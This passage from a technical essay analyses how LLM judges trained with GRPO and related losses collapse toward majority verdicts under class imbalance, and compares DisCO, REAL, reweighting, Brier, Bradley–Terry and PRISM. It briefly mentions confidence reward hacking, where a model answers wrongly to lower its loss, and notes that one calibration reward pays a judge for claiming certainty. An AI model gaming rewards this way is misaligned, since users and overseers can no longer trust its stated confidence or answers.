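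DisCO removes the weight altogether and makes three other changes. It uses scores without clipping, replaces the usual KL penalty with one that acts only when an update moves the model further than a set limit, and concentrates on the wrong outputs with the highest scores. The last change deals with imbalance within a group. Suppose the one right output scores 0.5, one wrong output scores 0.9 and 99 other wrong outputs score 0.001. The AUROC is 0.99, but the model is still more likely to produce the wrong output that scores 0.9 than the right one.

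On six maths tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 53.3% after training with DisCO and 45.7% after GRPO. When Li and colleagues removed only the difficulty weight from GRPO, the share of questions that the model always got right rose faster. But DisCO's full gain over GRPO comes from several changes. A simpler version of DisCO, without the focus on high-scoring wrong outputs, also beat the other methods they used to train models.

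For a blind judge, removing the weight also removes something that slows the collapse. With log-probabilities as scores and the simpler version of DisCO, every informative group pushes the logit by +1 if it is about a correct answer and by −1 if it is about an error. In large groups the net push is 2π − 1, or 0.8 in the running example, at any value of q. Under GRPO, it falls to 0.08 by q = 0.99.

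### REAL and rewards as class labels

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, treat each reward as a class label instead of a number that scales the update. Their method, REAL, gives every output a score s, the average change in the log-probability of its tokens since the model sampled it. A positive score means that training has made the output more likely. With a temperature τ, the loss for a group is

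log(1 + Σ exp(−s/τ) over right outputs) + log(1 + Σ exp(s/τ) over wrong outputs)

The 1 inside each logarithm makes zero the reference score, so right outputs have to score above zero and wrong ones below it. Without the 1, the loss would depend mainly on the gap between their scores, which can widen even while both kinds of output become less likely.

Zhai and colleagues designed REAL to fix two problems with GRPO's gradients. GRPO's update for a token is proportional to the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Tokens in right outputs therefore get a smaller update if they have become less likely, when they should get a larger one. Tokens in wrong outputs get larger updates as they become more likely, with no upper limit. REAL gives larger updates to right outputs that have become less likely and wrong outputs that have become more likely, and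 it limits the weight on any output to 1/τ. In practice, few tokens change enough in probability for GRPO's updates to be far off. In one GRPO run, about 99% of tokens stayed within the range where clipping doesn't apply, and the average gradient was close to 1 for nearly all of them.

The table shows average accuracy on the same six maths tests. For DAPO, Li and colleagues used its objective without dynamic sampling. GSPO is a GRPO variant that compares probabilities for whole outputs instead of single tokens.

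| Method | 1.5B model, Li and colleagues | 1.5B model, Zhai and colleagues | 7B model, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6% | 37.6% | 51.3% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 43.1% | 59.2% |
| DAPO | 47.3% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| GSPO | not tested | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| DisCO | 53.3% | not tested | 62.5% |
| REAL | not tested | 52.6% | 63.2% |

DisCO and REAL both clearly beat GRPO, but REAL's lead over GSPO is only 0.7 points on the smaller model. The two papers' results for GRPO on that model differ by 2.6 points, so we can't tell from the table whether DisCO or REAL is better. Removing REAL's anchor lowered its average from 52.6% to 51.4%, and replacing its loss with ordinary binary cross-entropy lowered it to 50.4%.

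REAL also learns from groups in which every output earns the same reward. If all eight outputs are wrong, the second logarithm still pushes their scores below zero, so a collapsed judge gets some correction when it unanimously accepts a wrong answer. This correction is weak because pushing down the probability of a verdict the judge already gives 99% of the time has little effect on its logit. Groups that unanimously accept correct answers push the other way, and with π = 0.9 there are nine times as many of them. At the start of each update, when every score is zero, reversing an answer's label exactly reverses the push on a blind judge, so the direction of the net push again depends on 2π − 1.

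When an ordinary classifier is trained with cross-entropy, its best constant forecast is the base rate, which protects it from collapse. The cross-entropy version lacks this protection because the score in REAL measures how much an output's probability has changed since sampling, and it returns to zero with every new batch. The judge's probability of saying "correct" therefore doesn't have to stay at 0.9, and the next batch can push it higher.

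## Can balancing, reweighting or calibrated rewards repair the binary signal?

The push on a blind judge toward the majority verdict contains the factor 2π − 1, which becomes zero when balancing or reweighting makes the two classes count equally. The judge then gains nothing by always giving the majority verdict, but it doesn't necessarily learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibrated rewards leave the base rate unchanged and reward accurate forecasts, so a judge gets a higher reward whenever its forecasts follow real evidence.

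### Class weights

Suppose a right verdict earns w₊ when the answer is correct and w₋ when it is incorrect. Saying "correct" then earns w₊p(x) on average and saying "incorrect" earns w₋(1 − p(x)), so the best verdict is "correct" when

L(x) > (w₋ / w₊) × (1 − π) / π

The weights move the cut-off on the likelihood ratio and leave the evidence as it was. The usual choice is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, with w₊ = 1/(2π) and w₋ = 1/(2(1 − π)). The cut-off is then 1, and the expected reward is

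(true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

Weighting the two classes equally turns the average reward into balanced accuracy, which is one half for every constant judge. Among the 1,000 answers, a right verdict is worth 0.56 points on a correct answer and 5 points on an error. Always saying "correct" and always saying "incorrect" each earn 500 points, while the imperfect judge earns 800. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers instead gives the same average reward.

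In the Gaussian example with π = 0.9, reweighting increases the best rule's lead over a constant judge from 0.13 points to 19.1. A developer could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold on the score s from −1.70 to 0.5 after training. An answer with a score of 0.5 has a 90% chance of being correct, which is the base rate. Weights can still help during training, because an unweighted 0/1 reward may leave a judge with no usable scores to threshold.

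GRPO cancels class weights if the developer applies them to the rewards. All the verdicts in a group are about the same answer, so their rewards carry the same weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it. The developer has to weight each group's loss instead, or sample the classes equally.

Balancing the classes removes the advantage of a constant verdict but doesn't penalize it. A blind judge that says "correct" with probability q earns q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half for any q. The gradient is zero everywhere, so a blind judge that has already collapsed to a constant verdict stays there.

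On balanced data, a judge that can distinguish correct answers from errors even slightly can still receive a nonzero average gradient. Suppose it accepts every correct answer with probability 0.99 and every error with probability 0.95. The average gradient on a logit shared by all answers is ½(0.99 × 0.01 − 0.95 × 0.05), or about −0.019, so training makes the judge less willing to accept. Errors have the larger effect because the judge's verdicts on them are less certain.

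Weights also balance the classes only on average. If 90% of answers are correct, about 18.5% of random batches of 16 contain no incorrect answers, so no weight can help in those steps. Sampling the classes equally avoids this problem.

### More of a label without more discrimination

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, tested what happens when training data contain more of one class. Their model reads a Chinese criminal case and predicts whether prosecutors will charge the suspect or drop the case for one of three reasons: the evidence is insufficient, the suspect isn't criminally liable, or the suspect is guilty but prosecutors waive punishment.

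They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on sets of 2,000 cases. In one set, each of the four classes made up 25% of the cases. In the others, one of the three non-prosecution classes made up 40% or 55%. The reward depended only on the output's format and whether the label was right. They then tested the models on 4,630 separate cases in which non-prosecution was much rarer. For each non-prosecution class, the table compares Qwen3-8B before this training with the model trained on the set where that class made up 55%.

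| Class | Precision, untrained | Precision, 55% share | Recall, untrained | Recall, 55% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Punishment waived | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Not criminally liable | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

After training, the model gave the "insufficient evidence" label to about 30 times as many cases as before. For each of these labels that was right, more than 11 were wrong. F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a class's labels that are right) and recall (the share of a class's cases that get its label), fell from 0.34 to 0.14.

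Lu and colleagues conclude that training made the model give the label more often without teaching it the legal criteria behind the label. The table clearly shows the increase, but whether the model learned the criteria is harder to establish from precision and recall. In the Gaussian example, if the class of interest makes up 5% of cases, a threshold midway between the two averages gives a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.11, although the AUROC is still 0.76. So a shift in the threshold can produce this pattern even if the model ranks cases just as well as before. An AUROC for each class would show whether its ranking had improved.

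The "not criminally liable" class seems to have failed differently. The training reward stayed around 0.45 whatever the share of that class. If a right label earns 1, always giving this label would have earned about 0.55 when the class's share was largest, so the model hadn't learned to give it every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model gave this label too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, but the untrained model already gave it in 27% of the cases that called for it, a higher rate than for either of the other two classes.

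Balancing worked better for the judge in *Critique to Verify* and for the hospital classifier trained with BD-GRPO. Both times it moved the training data towards equal classes, whereas giving one class a 55% share in a four-class task creates a new majority. If the model can't extract the evidence it needs from the cases, neither balancing nor oversampling will supply it.

### A loss that pushes back

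The G-mean loss does repel a judge from constant verdicts. It is based on the geometric mean of the two rates:

loss = 1 − √(true positive rate × true negative rate)

A judge that always gives the same answer has either a true positive rate (TPR) or a true negative rate (TNR) of zero, so it gets the worst possible loss. Li and colleagues, who simulated the staff attendance records, made the loss differentiable by replacing each rate with the average probability the model gives to the right label. They trained on a logarithmic version, −½ ln(TPR × TNR).

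For a blind judge, TPR is q and TNR is 1 − q, and the push on the logit is ½ − q. At q = 0.99 this is −0.49, whereas the balanced reward gives no push. More generally, the paper shows that when positives are the majority, the ratio of their total pull on the predictions to that of the negatives is TNR/TPR, whatever the base rate. If the model accepts 99% of positives and rejects only 2% of negatives, the negatives' total pull is about 50 times that of the positives.

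This push only moves a blind judge toward answering by coin toss, which is no more informative than a constant answer. Cross-entropy with balanced class weights also gives a blind judge a push of exactly ½ − q. The strong correction therefore comes from the logarithm, and a developer can get it without the geometric mean.

The weighted loss performed better overall in the experiment. Cross-entropy with weights that exactly offset the class ratio identified 81.3% of absences, and the G-mean loss identified 84.4%. But their balanced accuracies were 0.888 and 0.734, which imply that the weighted model wrongly predicted absence for about 4% of attendances and the G-mean model for about 38%.

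Li and colleagues recommend the G-mean loss when the class ratio is unknown, since it has no weight to set, but a developer with a labelled training set can find the ratio by counting the examples in each class. The G-mean loss also needs minority examples in each batch. A batch of 16 contained 0.37 absences on average, and the model did badly with batches smaller than 64.

The exact weight matters, but its effect is less regular than the theory suggests. In the paper's account, the share of absences identified rises steadily as the majority's weight falls towards the balanced value of 0.023. With plain weighted cross-entropy, however, the share was 40% at a weight of 0.20, 67% at 0.10, 65% at 0.05 and 81% at 0.023, so it dipped slightly between 0.10 and 0.05.

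### Balanced verdicts as comparisons

If a₊ is the share of positives that the judge accepts and a₋ is the share of negatives that it accepts, the balanced reward is

½ + ½(a₊ − a₋)

When the classes are balanced, the judge's expected reward depends only on the difference between its acceptance rates for correct answers and for errors. Suppose it judges one correct answer and one error, and gets a point for each right verdict. It gets two points if it accepts only the correct answer, none if it accepts only the error, and one if it gives both the same verdict, as a constant judge always does.

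In an appendix to *CoVerRL*, Pan and colleagues argue that balanced sampling therefore amounts to implicit preference optimisation. They compare it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Let p₊ be the judge's probability of accepting the majority answer, which the method treats as correct, and p₋ its probability of accepting a rival answer. They derive the GRPO gradient for each group of verdicts, assume that the judge is about equally good on both, and add the gradients together. The result is proportional to

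∇ log p₊ − ∇ log p₋

DPO's gradient has the same form, with the preferred output in the first term and the rejected output in the second.

One step approximates the gradient of log(1 − p) as minus the gradient of log p. The exact relation includes a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99. The approximation is therefore worst for a nearly collapsed judge.

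The approximation isn't actually needed. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits of p₊ and p₋, the exact GRPO gradient in large groups is

√(p₊(1 − p₊)) ∇z₊ − √(p₋(1 − p₋)) ∇z₋

When the two square roots are equal, this is a multiple of the gradient of z₊ − z₋, the margin between the two answers. So the argument still holds, with logits in place of log-probabilities.

This resembles DPO but is not fully equivalent to it. DPO compares two outputs for the same prompt, while here the prompts differ because each contains a different answer to judge. The weights also differ. If the judge accepts both answers with probability 0.99, each square root is about 0.1. The Bradley–Terry loss would give such a tie a weight of 0.5 and so push about five times as hard to separate the answers.

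Pan and colleagues also point out that GRPO gives more weight to whichever kind of answer the judge is less certain about, which they call an automatic curriculum. If the judge accepts majority answers with probability 0.95 and rivals with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.22 and 0.5, so training focuses on rejecting the rivals. This helps when the judge is uncertain about errors, but the training signal is weak once the judge accepts them with high probability.

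### The Brier reward

Suppose a judge states a probability c that an answer is correct and earns 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A judge that always gives the same forecast has an expected loss of

π(1 − c)² + (1 − π)c² = π(1 − π) + (c − π)²

The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate π, which has a loss of π(1 − π). When π = 0.9, this loss is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always forecasting 1, so the judge lowers its loss by being less certain.

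A judge that can use evidence does best by forecasting p(x), and its expected loss is then

π(1 − π) − variance of p(x)

As with cross-entropy, any information that makes p(x) differ between answers reduces the loss, even if it never changes a verdict. In the Gaussian example, the loss falls about 10%, from 0.090 to about 0.081.

The verdicts at a cut-off of one half can still be almost constant, as they are in that example. To give both kinds of answer equal weight, the developer can set the cut-off at the base rate π, because p(x) is above π exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. With π = 0.9, an answer with a forecast of 85% is then rejected.

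Balancing the data changes what the forecasts mean. A judge trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers will forecast 50% when it has no evidence, even if 90% of answers are correct in use. To correct this, the developer can multiply each forecast's odds by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of answers that are correct in use. With π = 0.9, a forecast of 50% becomes 90%.

The Brier reward also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best forecasts. If a sigmoid produces the forecast c, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit is 2(p(x) − c)c(1 − c), which shrinks toward zero as c approaches 0 or 1. For an answer with a 5% chance of being correct and a forecast of 99%, the gradient's magnitude is 0.019, which is twice that of a 0/1 reward but only a fiftieth of that of cross-entropy. A model that writes its confidence as text has a similar problem, because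 the reward can reinforce a lower number only if the model sometimes writes one.

These results apply to a model that judges other models' answers. A model that also chooses its own answers may lower its loss by answering wrongly, which is the confidence reward hacking that Tan and colleagues studied.

### Weighted probes for correctness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used weighted cross-entropy to train probes that predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answer is correct. Each probe, often just a linear layer, reads the model's internal activity at the end of a passage containing an answer. On the easier datasets, most of these answers were correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, between 64% and 84% of the answers in the training data were correct for each of the five models with reported figures.

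They multiplied the loss on correct answers by wα, where w is the ratio of incorrect to correct answers and α is a number chosen by search. Setting α to 1 would balance the classes. But the search ranked probes mainly by their accuracy on validation data, and on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set, the selected α was 2 or 3 for all 12 probes. For one model with 71% correct answers, w was 0.41 and α was 3, so each correct answer had about 1.2 times the weight of an incorrect one, even though correct answers were already the majority.

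Many of the probes still worked well. For the largest model, the GSM8K probe had a Brier loss of 0.07, compared with about 0.13 for a constant forecast at the 84% base rate in the probe's training data.

The GSM8K probe for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was close to constant. It accepted 99% of the correct answers and had an accuracy of 0.83, but its macro-F1 was only 0.49, which implies that it rejected roughly 4% of the wrong answers. Its Brier loss was 0.13, compared with about 0.14 for a constant forecast at the base rate implied by these figures. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but that doesn't show that the probe could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, because a constant forecast at the base rate has a calibration error of zero.

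Zhang and colleagues don't compare weighted with unweighted training, so we can't tell from their results how much the weights helped. They do show that a probe's scores can be useful at a suitable threshold. One model stopped reasoning once its probe's estimate that an answer was correct rose above 0.85. This reduced token use by 24%, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping.

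### A confidence-weighted reward

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, trained two small language models on eight yes/no classification tasks with a reward that depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives a verdict with probability p, the reward is

κ × s × ln p

where s is positive for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one, and κ sets the scale. Since ln p is never positive, the formula as printed penalises right verdicts and rewards wrong ones if κ is positive. Their implementation presumably reverses a sign somewhere.

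Even with the sign corrected, the reward doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. Taking s as 1 or −1 and leaving out κ, the average push on a blind judge's logit is

(2π − 1) q(1 − q) × (−ln q − ln(1 − q))

The last factor is always positive, so the judge still moves towards the majority verdict. A confident mistake also gets almost no penalty, because −ln 0.99 is about 0.01. This calculation treats the reward as fixed during each update, as the paper's algorithm does.

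The full method also includes a supervised cross-entropy term and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over both verdicts. Either could help prevent collapse, so good results wouldn't show that the confidence-weighted reward was responsible.

Most of the reported accuracies are between 94% and 99.6%. Pandey and Jin present the method as a remedy for class imbalance among other problems, but they don't report the class shares, so we can't tell from the accuracies how well it handles imbalance. The supervised baseline also looks faulty. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is easy for a language model, yet after ten passes through labelled reviews, one model classified only 55% of them correctly.

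Results on new data were much weaker. The same model scored up to 97.2% on a set of causal reasoning questions but exactly 50.0% on a newly generated version, where the other model scored 87.5%. After training on one of two content-safety datasets, the models had between 53.5% and 62.3% accuracy on the other.

Ordinary PPO may have trained both models to give the same verdict every time. They scored exactly 39.97% on a fact-checking dataset, which would be a strange coincidence otherwise. If so, they always chose the minority class, even though an ordinary 0/1 reward favours the majority class.

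Removing the entropy bonus lowered average accuracy to about 30% for both models. Pandey and Jin describe this as near-collapse, but the models can't simply have been giving the same verdict every time. That would have scored about 50% on the film reviews, which are evenly split between positive and negative, and the models scored 7.7% and 4.8%. They must have given the wrong verdict on most reviews or produced outputs that didn't count as verdicts.

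Another comparison tests a version of the method with one component removed. Its average accuracies were 81.8% and 91.2%, against about 97% and 98% for the full method. According to the heading, the removed component is equal sampling of the classes, but according to the text, this version keeps equal sampling and removes the new objective. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much balancing contributed.

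### Graded rewards

A graded reward gives partial credit, which helps when a 0/1 reward would score outputs of different quality 0. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model has to match parts of the claim to the source, explain its reasoning, give a verdict with a confidence, and diagnose any error. GRPO made no progress in 350 steps when the reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise.

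They replaced this with a score that weights evidence and reasoning at 0.30 each, verdict and diagnosis at 0.15 each, and format at 0.10. A well-reasoned response with the wrong verdict now earned about 0.63 instead of 0. F1 on their main test rose from 64.9 to 69.0, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 72% to 100%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the earlier stall to groups in which nearly every output earned 0. But they estimate the initial success rate at about 37%, and at that rate only 2.5% of groups of eight independent samples would be uninformative. Either successes were concentrated in certain examples, or something else caused the stall.

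Their reward doesn't address class imbalance, because it still includes a term for the right verdict, which favours the majority. It also adds up to 0.15 for confidence in a right verdict and subtracts up to 0.10 for confidence in a wrong one. They call this calibration, but if a verdict has probability p of being right, stating confidence c adds c(0.25p − 0.10) to the reward on average. This is highest at c = 1 whenever p is above 0.4, so a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets the most reward by claiming to be certain.

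*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to score how well an image matches its description. The judge splits the description into smaller questions, and the true score S is the share of them that the image satisfies. The reward for a predicted score Ŝ is 1 − |Ŝ − S|. The judge also trains on the smaller questions separately, with a 0/1 reward for each.

They prove that such graded scores are better than pass/fail verdicts for training an image generator, provided the scores are accurate. Suppose there are three questions and an image is equally likely to satisfy none, one, two or all of them. Among pairs of images that satisfy different numbers of questions, the graded score orders every pair correctly, while pass/fail verdicts order only half of them correctly because they treat all imperfect images alike.

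However, rewarding the judge by absolute error can favor a constant output even more than a pass/fail reward does. If 90% of images satisfy every question and the rest satisfy half of them on average, a judge that always gives a score of 1 earns an average reward of 0.95, while a pass/fail judge that always says "pass" earns 0.90. When the true score can only be 0 or 1, the best constant under absolute error is the majority label, as with a 0/1 reward. Under the Brier reward, which uses squared error, the best constant is the base rate.

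Liu and colleagues controlled the balance separately by keeping fully correct images at 30% of the training samples. On a broad test of visual judgment, their graded judge scored 0.684 and a binary judge scored 0.672. Both had supervised training and reinforcement learning, but only the graded judge had the extra training on smaller questions, so even this small gain may not come from the graded score itself.

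## How do pairwise and margin losses remove the advantage of a constant score?

When the classes are balanced, a constant verdict earns no more reward than random guessing, but a 0/1 reward still gives almost no learning signal to a judge that has already collapsed. A pairwise loss uses scores instead of verdicts. It depends only on how much higher the judge scores a correct answer than an incorrect one. If the judge gives every answer the same score, this difference is zero for every pair, whatever the base rate.

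### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model was first a way to rank competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. Each competitor has a score s, and the chance that the first beats the second is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ is the logistic function. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show when the same formula describes people comparing two responses from a language model. Suppose each response has a fixed quality, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers the first response.

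To train a judge, let s⁺ be the score of the correct answer, s⁻ the score of the incorrect one, and m = s⁺ − s⁻ the margin. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the right answer wins:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m)

The slope of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so gradient descent pushes s⁺ up and s⁻ down with equal strength, σ(−m). This strength is close to 1 when the incorrect answer scores much higher, 0.5 when the two scores are tied, and close to 0 when the correct answer scores much higher.

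If the judge adds the same number c to both scores, the margin (s⁺ + c) − (s⁻ + c) is still m. The loss doesn't change, so training doesn't push c up or down. With a 0/1 reward, the push on this shared offset contained the factor 2π − 1 and drove the judge towards the majority verdict.

A constant score has a margin of zero on every pair, so its pairwise logistic loss is log 2, or about 0.693, whether 50% or 99% of the answers are correct. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Under cross-entropy, the loss of the best constant forecast falls as the imbalance grows, from 0.693 on balanced data to 0.325 when 90% of the answers are correct and 0.056 when 99% are.

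When both answers are to the same question, any part of the score that depends only on the question also cancels, so a judge gains nothing by giving high scores to every answer to an easy question.

A judge that reads both answers and writes which is better can still give a constant output by always choosing the first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair as a classification problem in which swapping the two answers flips the label. If the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, always choosing the first is right 80% of the time. Putting each pair in random order lowers this to 50%. The order doesn't affect the loss for a judge that scores each answer separately.

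### A required margin

The hinge loss asks for a set lead and then stops:

loss = max(0, γ − m)

where γ is the required margin. *Confidence-Weighted Bipartite Ranking* (2016) uses this loss with γ = 1 to raise AUROC on imbalanced data. The table compares it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Margin m | Bradley–Terry loss | Strength of push | Hinge loss, γ = 1 | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
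| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A constant score has a hinge loss of γ at every base rate. The required margin γ must be positive, because with γ = 0 a tie has zero loss, the lowest possible, and a constant score ties every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because its slope is nonzero at a tie.

*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) shows that the hinge loss isn't consistent with AUROC, so even with unlimited data, the scores that minimise it may not give the best ranking. The pairwise logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, is consistent.

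### How much of the gain is only scale?

Cross-entropy can also move a judge away from a constant. We can compare the losses using a linear judge whose score is b + wx, where x is a feature of the answer that averages δ higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The judge starts with w = 0, so its score is the constant b.

Under cross-entropy, each answer pushes w by (y − q)x, where y is the label and q the forecast. If the judge starts from the best constant forecast, q = π, correct answers push by (1 − π)x and make up a share π of the data. Incorrect answers push by −πx and make up a share 1 − π. The average push is

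π(1 − π) × δ

which is 0.09δ when π = 0.9. Balanced cross-entropy, starting from a forecast of one half, gives 0.25δ. The Bradley–Terry loss gives 0.5δ, because every pair is tied.

| Objective | Starting constant | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 | π = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | "correct" 99% of the time | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| Cross-entropy | forecast of π | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Balanced cross-entropy | forecast of ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
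| Bradley–Terry | any score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three columns give the push on w in multiples of δ. (The first row also assumes that x is measured from its average over all answers.)

The last two rows differ by a factor of two only because cross-entropy averages over answers, while the Bradley–Terry loss averages over pairs of answers. Summing the balanced cross-entropy over both answers in a pair also gives 0.5δ. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel constant factors like this.

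The gap between 0.09 and 0.5 depends on the base rate, but it is a difference in learning speed. Ordinary cross-entropy still pushes w in the right direction, and at its best constant, no push on b competes with this. The judge in the first row is the one that is stuck, because its push is about 280 times weaker than under the Bradley–Terry loss at π = 0.9.

Given enough data and a flexible enough judge, the two losses even lead to the same ranking. The best score under the Bradley–Terry loss is ln L(x) plus any constant, where L(x) is the likelihood ratio. The best logit under cross-entropy is

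ln L(x) + ln(π/(1 − π))

so the base rate only adds an offset, and adding an offset can't change the order of the answers. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) gives a theorem that relates how far a classifier is from the best ranking to how far it is from the lowest logistic loss. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about reward models. Since a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, they argue, the Bradley–Terry model isn't a necessary choice, and an ordinary classifier can do the job.

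In practice, how a ranking loss compares with cross-entropy depends on the labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) trained *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, with both losses on each of two sets of labels. One set came from Monte Carlo sampling, in which a model completes the solution from a given step several times and the label reflects how often it succeeds. The other measured how much a step raised the model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones.

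| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Monte Carlo | Ranking | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Probability-based | Cross-entropy | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Probability-based | Ranking | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a judge can find faulty steps, and the MATH500 column shows how well it picks the best of eight solutions. Ranking helped a lot with the Monte Carlo labels on the first two tests, but with the better labels it made little difference or did slightly worse. On MATH500 it was worse with both. (Earlier comparisons were mixed as well, according to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026).)

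### Counting the pairs

A set with k correct and n − k incorrect answers contains k(n − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, make 90,000 such pairs. Each correct answer appears in 100 of them and each incorrect answer in 900, so the two classes have equal total weight.

With 16 answers to one question, the counts are:

| Correct answers | Pairs |
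|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 8 | 64 |
| 16 | 0 |

If only one answer is correct, it appears in all 15 pairs, so the judge still sees just one example of a correct answer. If that answer reached the right result by luck, the judge learns the wrong thing from every pair. Pairing changes how much each class counts, but it needs at least one answer from each class, so there are no pairs if no answer is correct.

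A question therefore yields no pairs exactly when a GRPO group of its answers would be uninformative. The other questions don't count equally unless the developer averages within each question first, because a question with eight correct answers has more than four times as many pairs as a question with one.

Graded labels give more pairs, but tied pairs are still excluded. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score a robot's progress from camera images and leaves out pairs with equal rewards. Pairing didn't fix every imbalance in the data, which contained many near-identical images from the beginning and end of each task. The researchers removed about half of the samples before forming pairs.

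Pairing answers to different questions produces more pairs, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in pairing only answers to the same question. But question-level offsets no longer cancel when the questions differ. If most correct answers come from easy questions, a judge can rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising which question is easier, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

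### PRISM

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of pairwise training against imbalance. It presents PRISM, a method for training process reward models. Most steps can be labelled correct even when most solutions fail, because one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are.

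The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a standard process reward model. On PRMBench, it accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones. Three of the other four models listed also accepted correct steps more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. The exception, GenPRM-7B, accepted 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of wrong ones, so imbalanced training data can't be the whole explanation.

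PRISM has three parts:

- **A pairwise loss.** The model sees a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution, and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss.
- **Hard negatives.** A later step from the same solution serves as an incorrect next step, because it comes too early. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels.
- **A curriculum.** Training begins with pairs that the model already separates widely and moves on to closer ones. It leaves out pairs in which the wrong step scores higher.

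The last choice is odd, since the model gets those pairs wrong and the Bradley–Terry loss gives them the largest gradients. The researchers consider them too difficult to learn from reliably.

The table separates the parts. "Wrong steps accepted" is the false positive rate.

| Training | Pairs | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
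| Pairwise loss | 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, curriculum | 12,000 | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, hard negatives | 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM (all three parts) | 132,000 | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The curriculum contributed little on the small dataset. Hard negatives barely helped with a pointwise loss, but adding them to pairwise training produced the largest drop. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the same model on identical positive and negative steps with each loss. The pointwise loss reduced the false positive rate from 69.3% to 67.3%, while the pairwise loss reduced it to 61.8%.

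That comparison holds the data fixed, but it doesn't show that the pairwise model became better at telling steps apart, because it reports only false positives, which a model can reduce by giving every step a lower score. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set the absolute level of the scores, so a false positive rate at a fixed threshold is a poor way to compare it with a loss that does.

Pairwise training may even make this model stricter. PRISM applies the loss to scores between 0 and 1. If a sigmoid produces these scores from logits, adding the same number to both logits can change the gap between the scores, and therefore the loss. Suppose a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one 0.80. Lowering both logits by 1 brings the scores to 0.68 and 0.60, which widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.08 and reduces the loss. Lowering every logit this way leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged, but more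 of them, right and wrong, will fall below the threshold.

The figures for the full method fit this explanation closely. If the scores of correct and wrong steps are normally distributed with the same spread, the acceptance rates imply that the two averages are 1.18 standard deviations apart for the original model and 1.21 for PRISM. On that assumption, the original model with a higher threshold could reject as many wrong steps as PRISM while accepting 86.5% of correct ones, compared with PRISM's 87.3%. However, real scores may not be normal, and Agrawal and colleagues plot both error rates across a range of thresholds and report a better trade-off for PRISM. AUROCs for the models in the table would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

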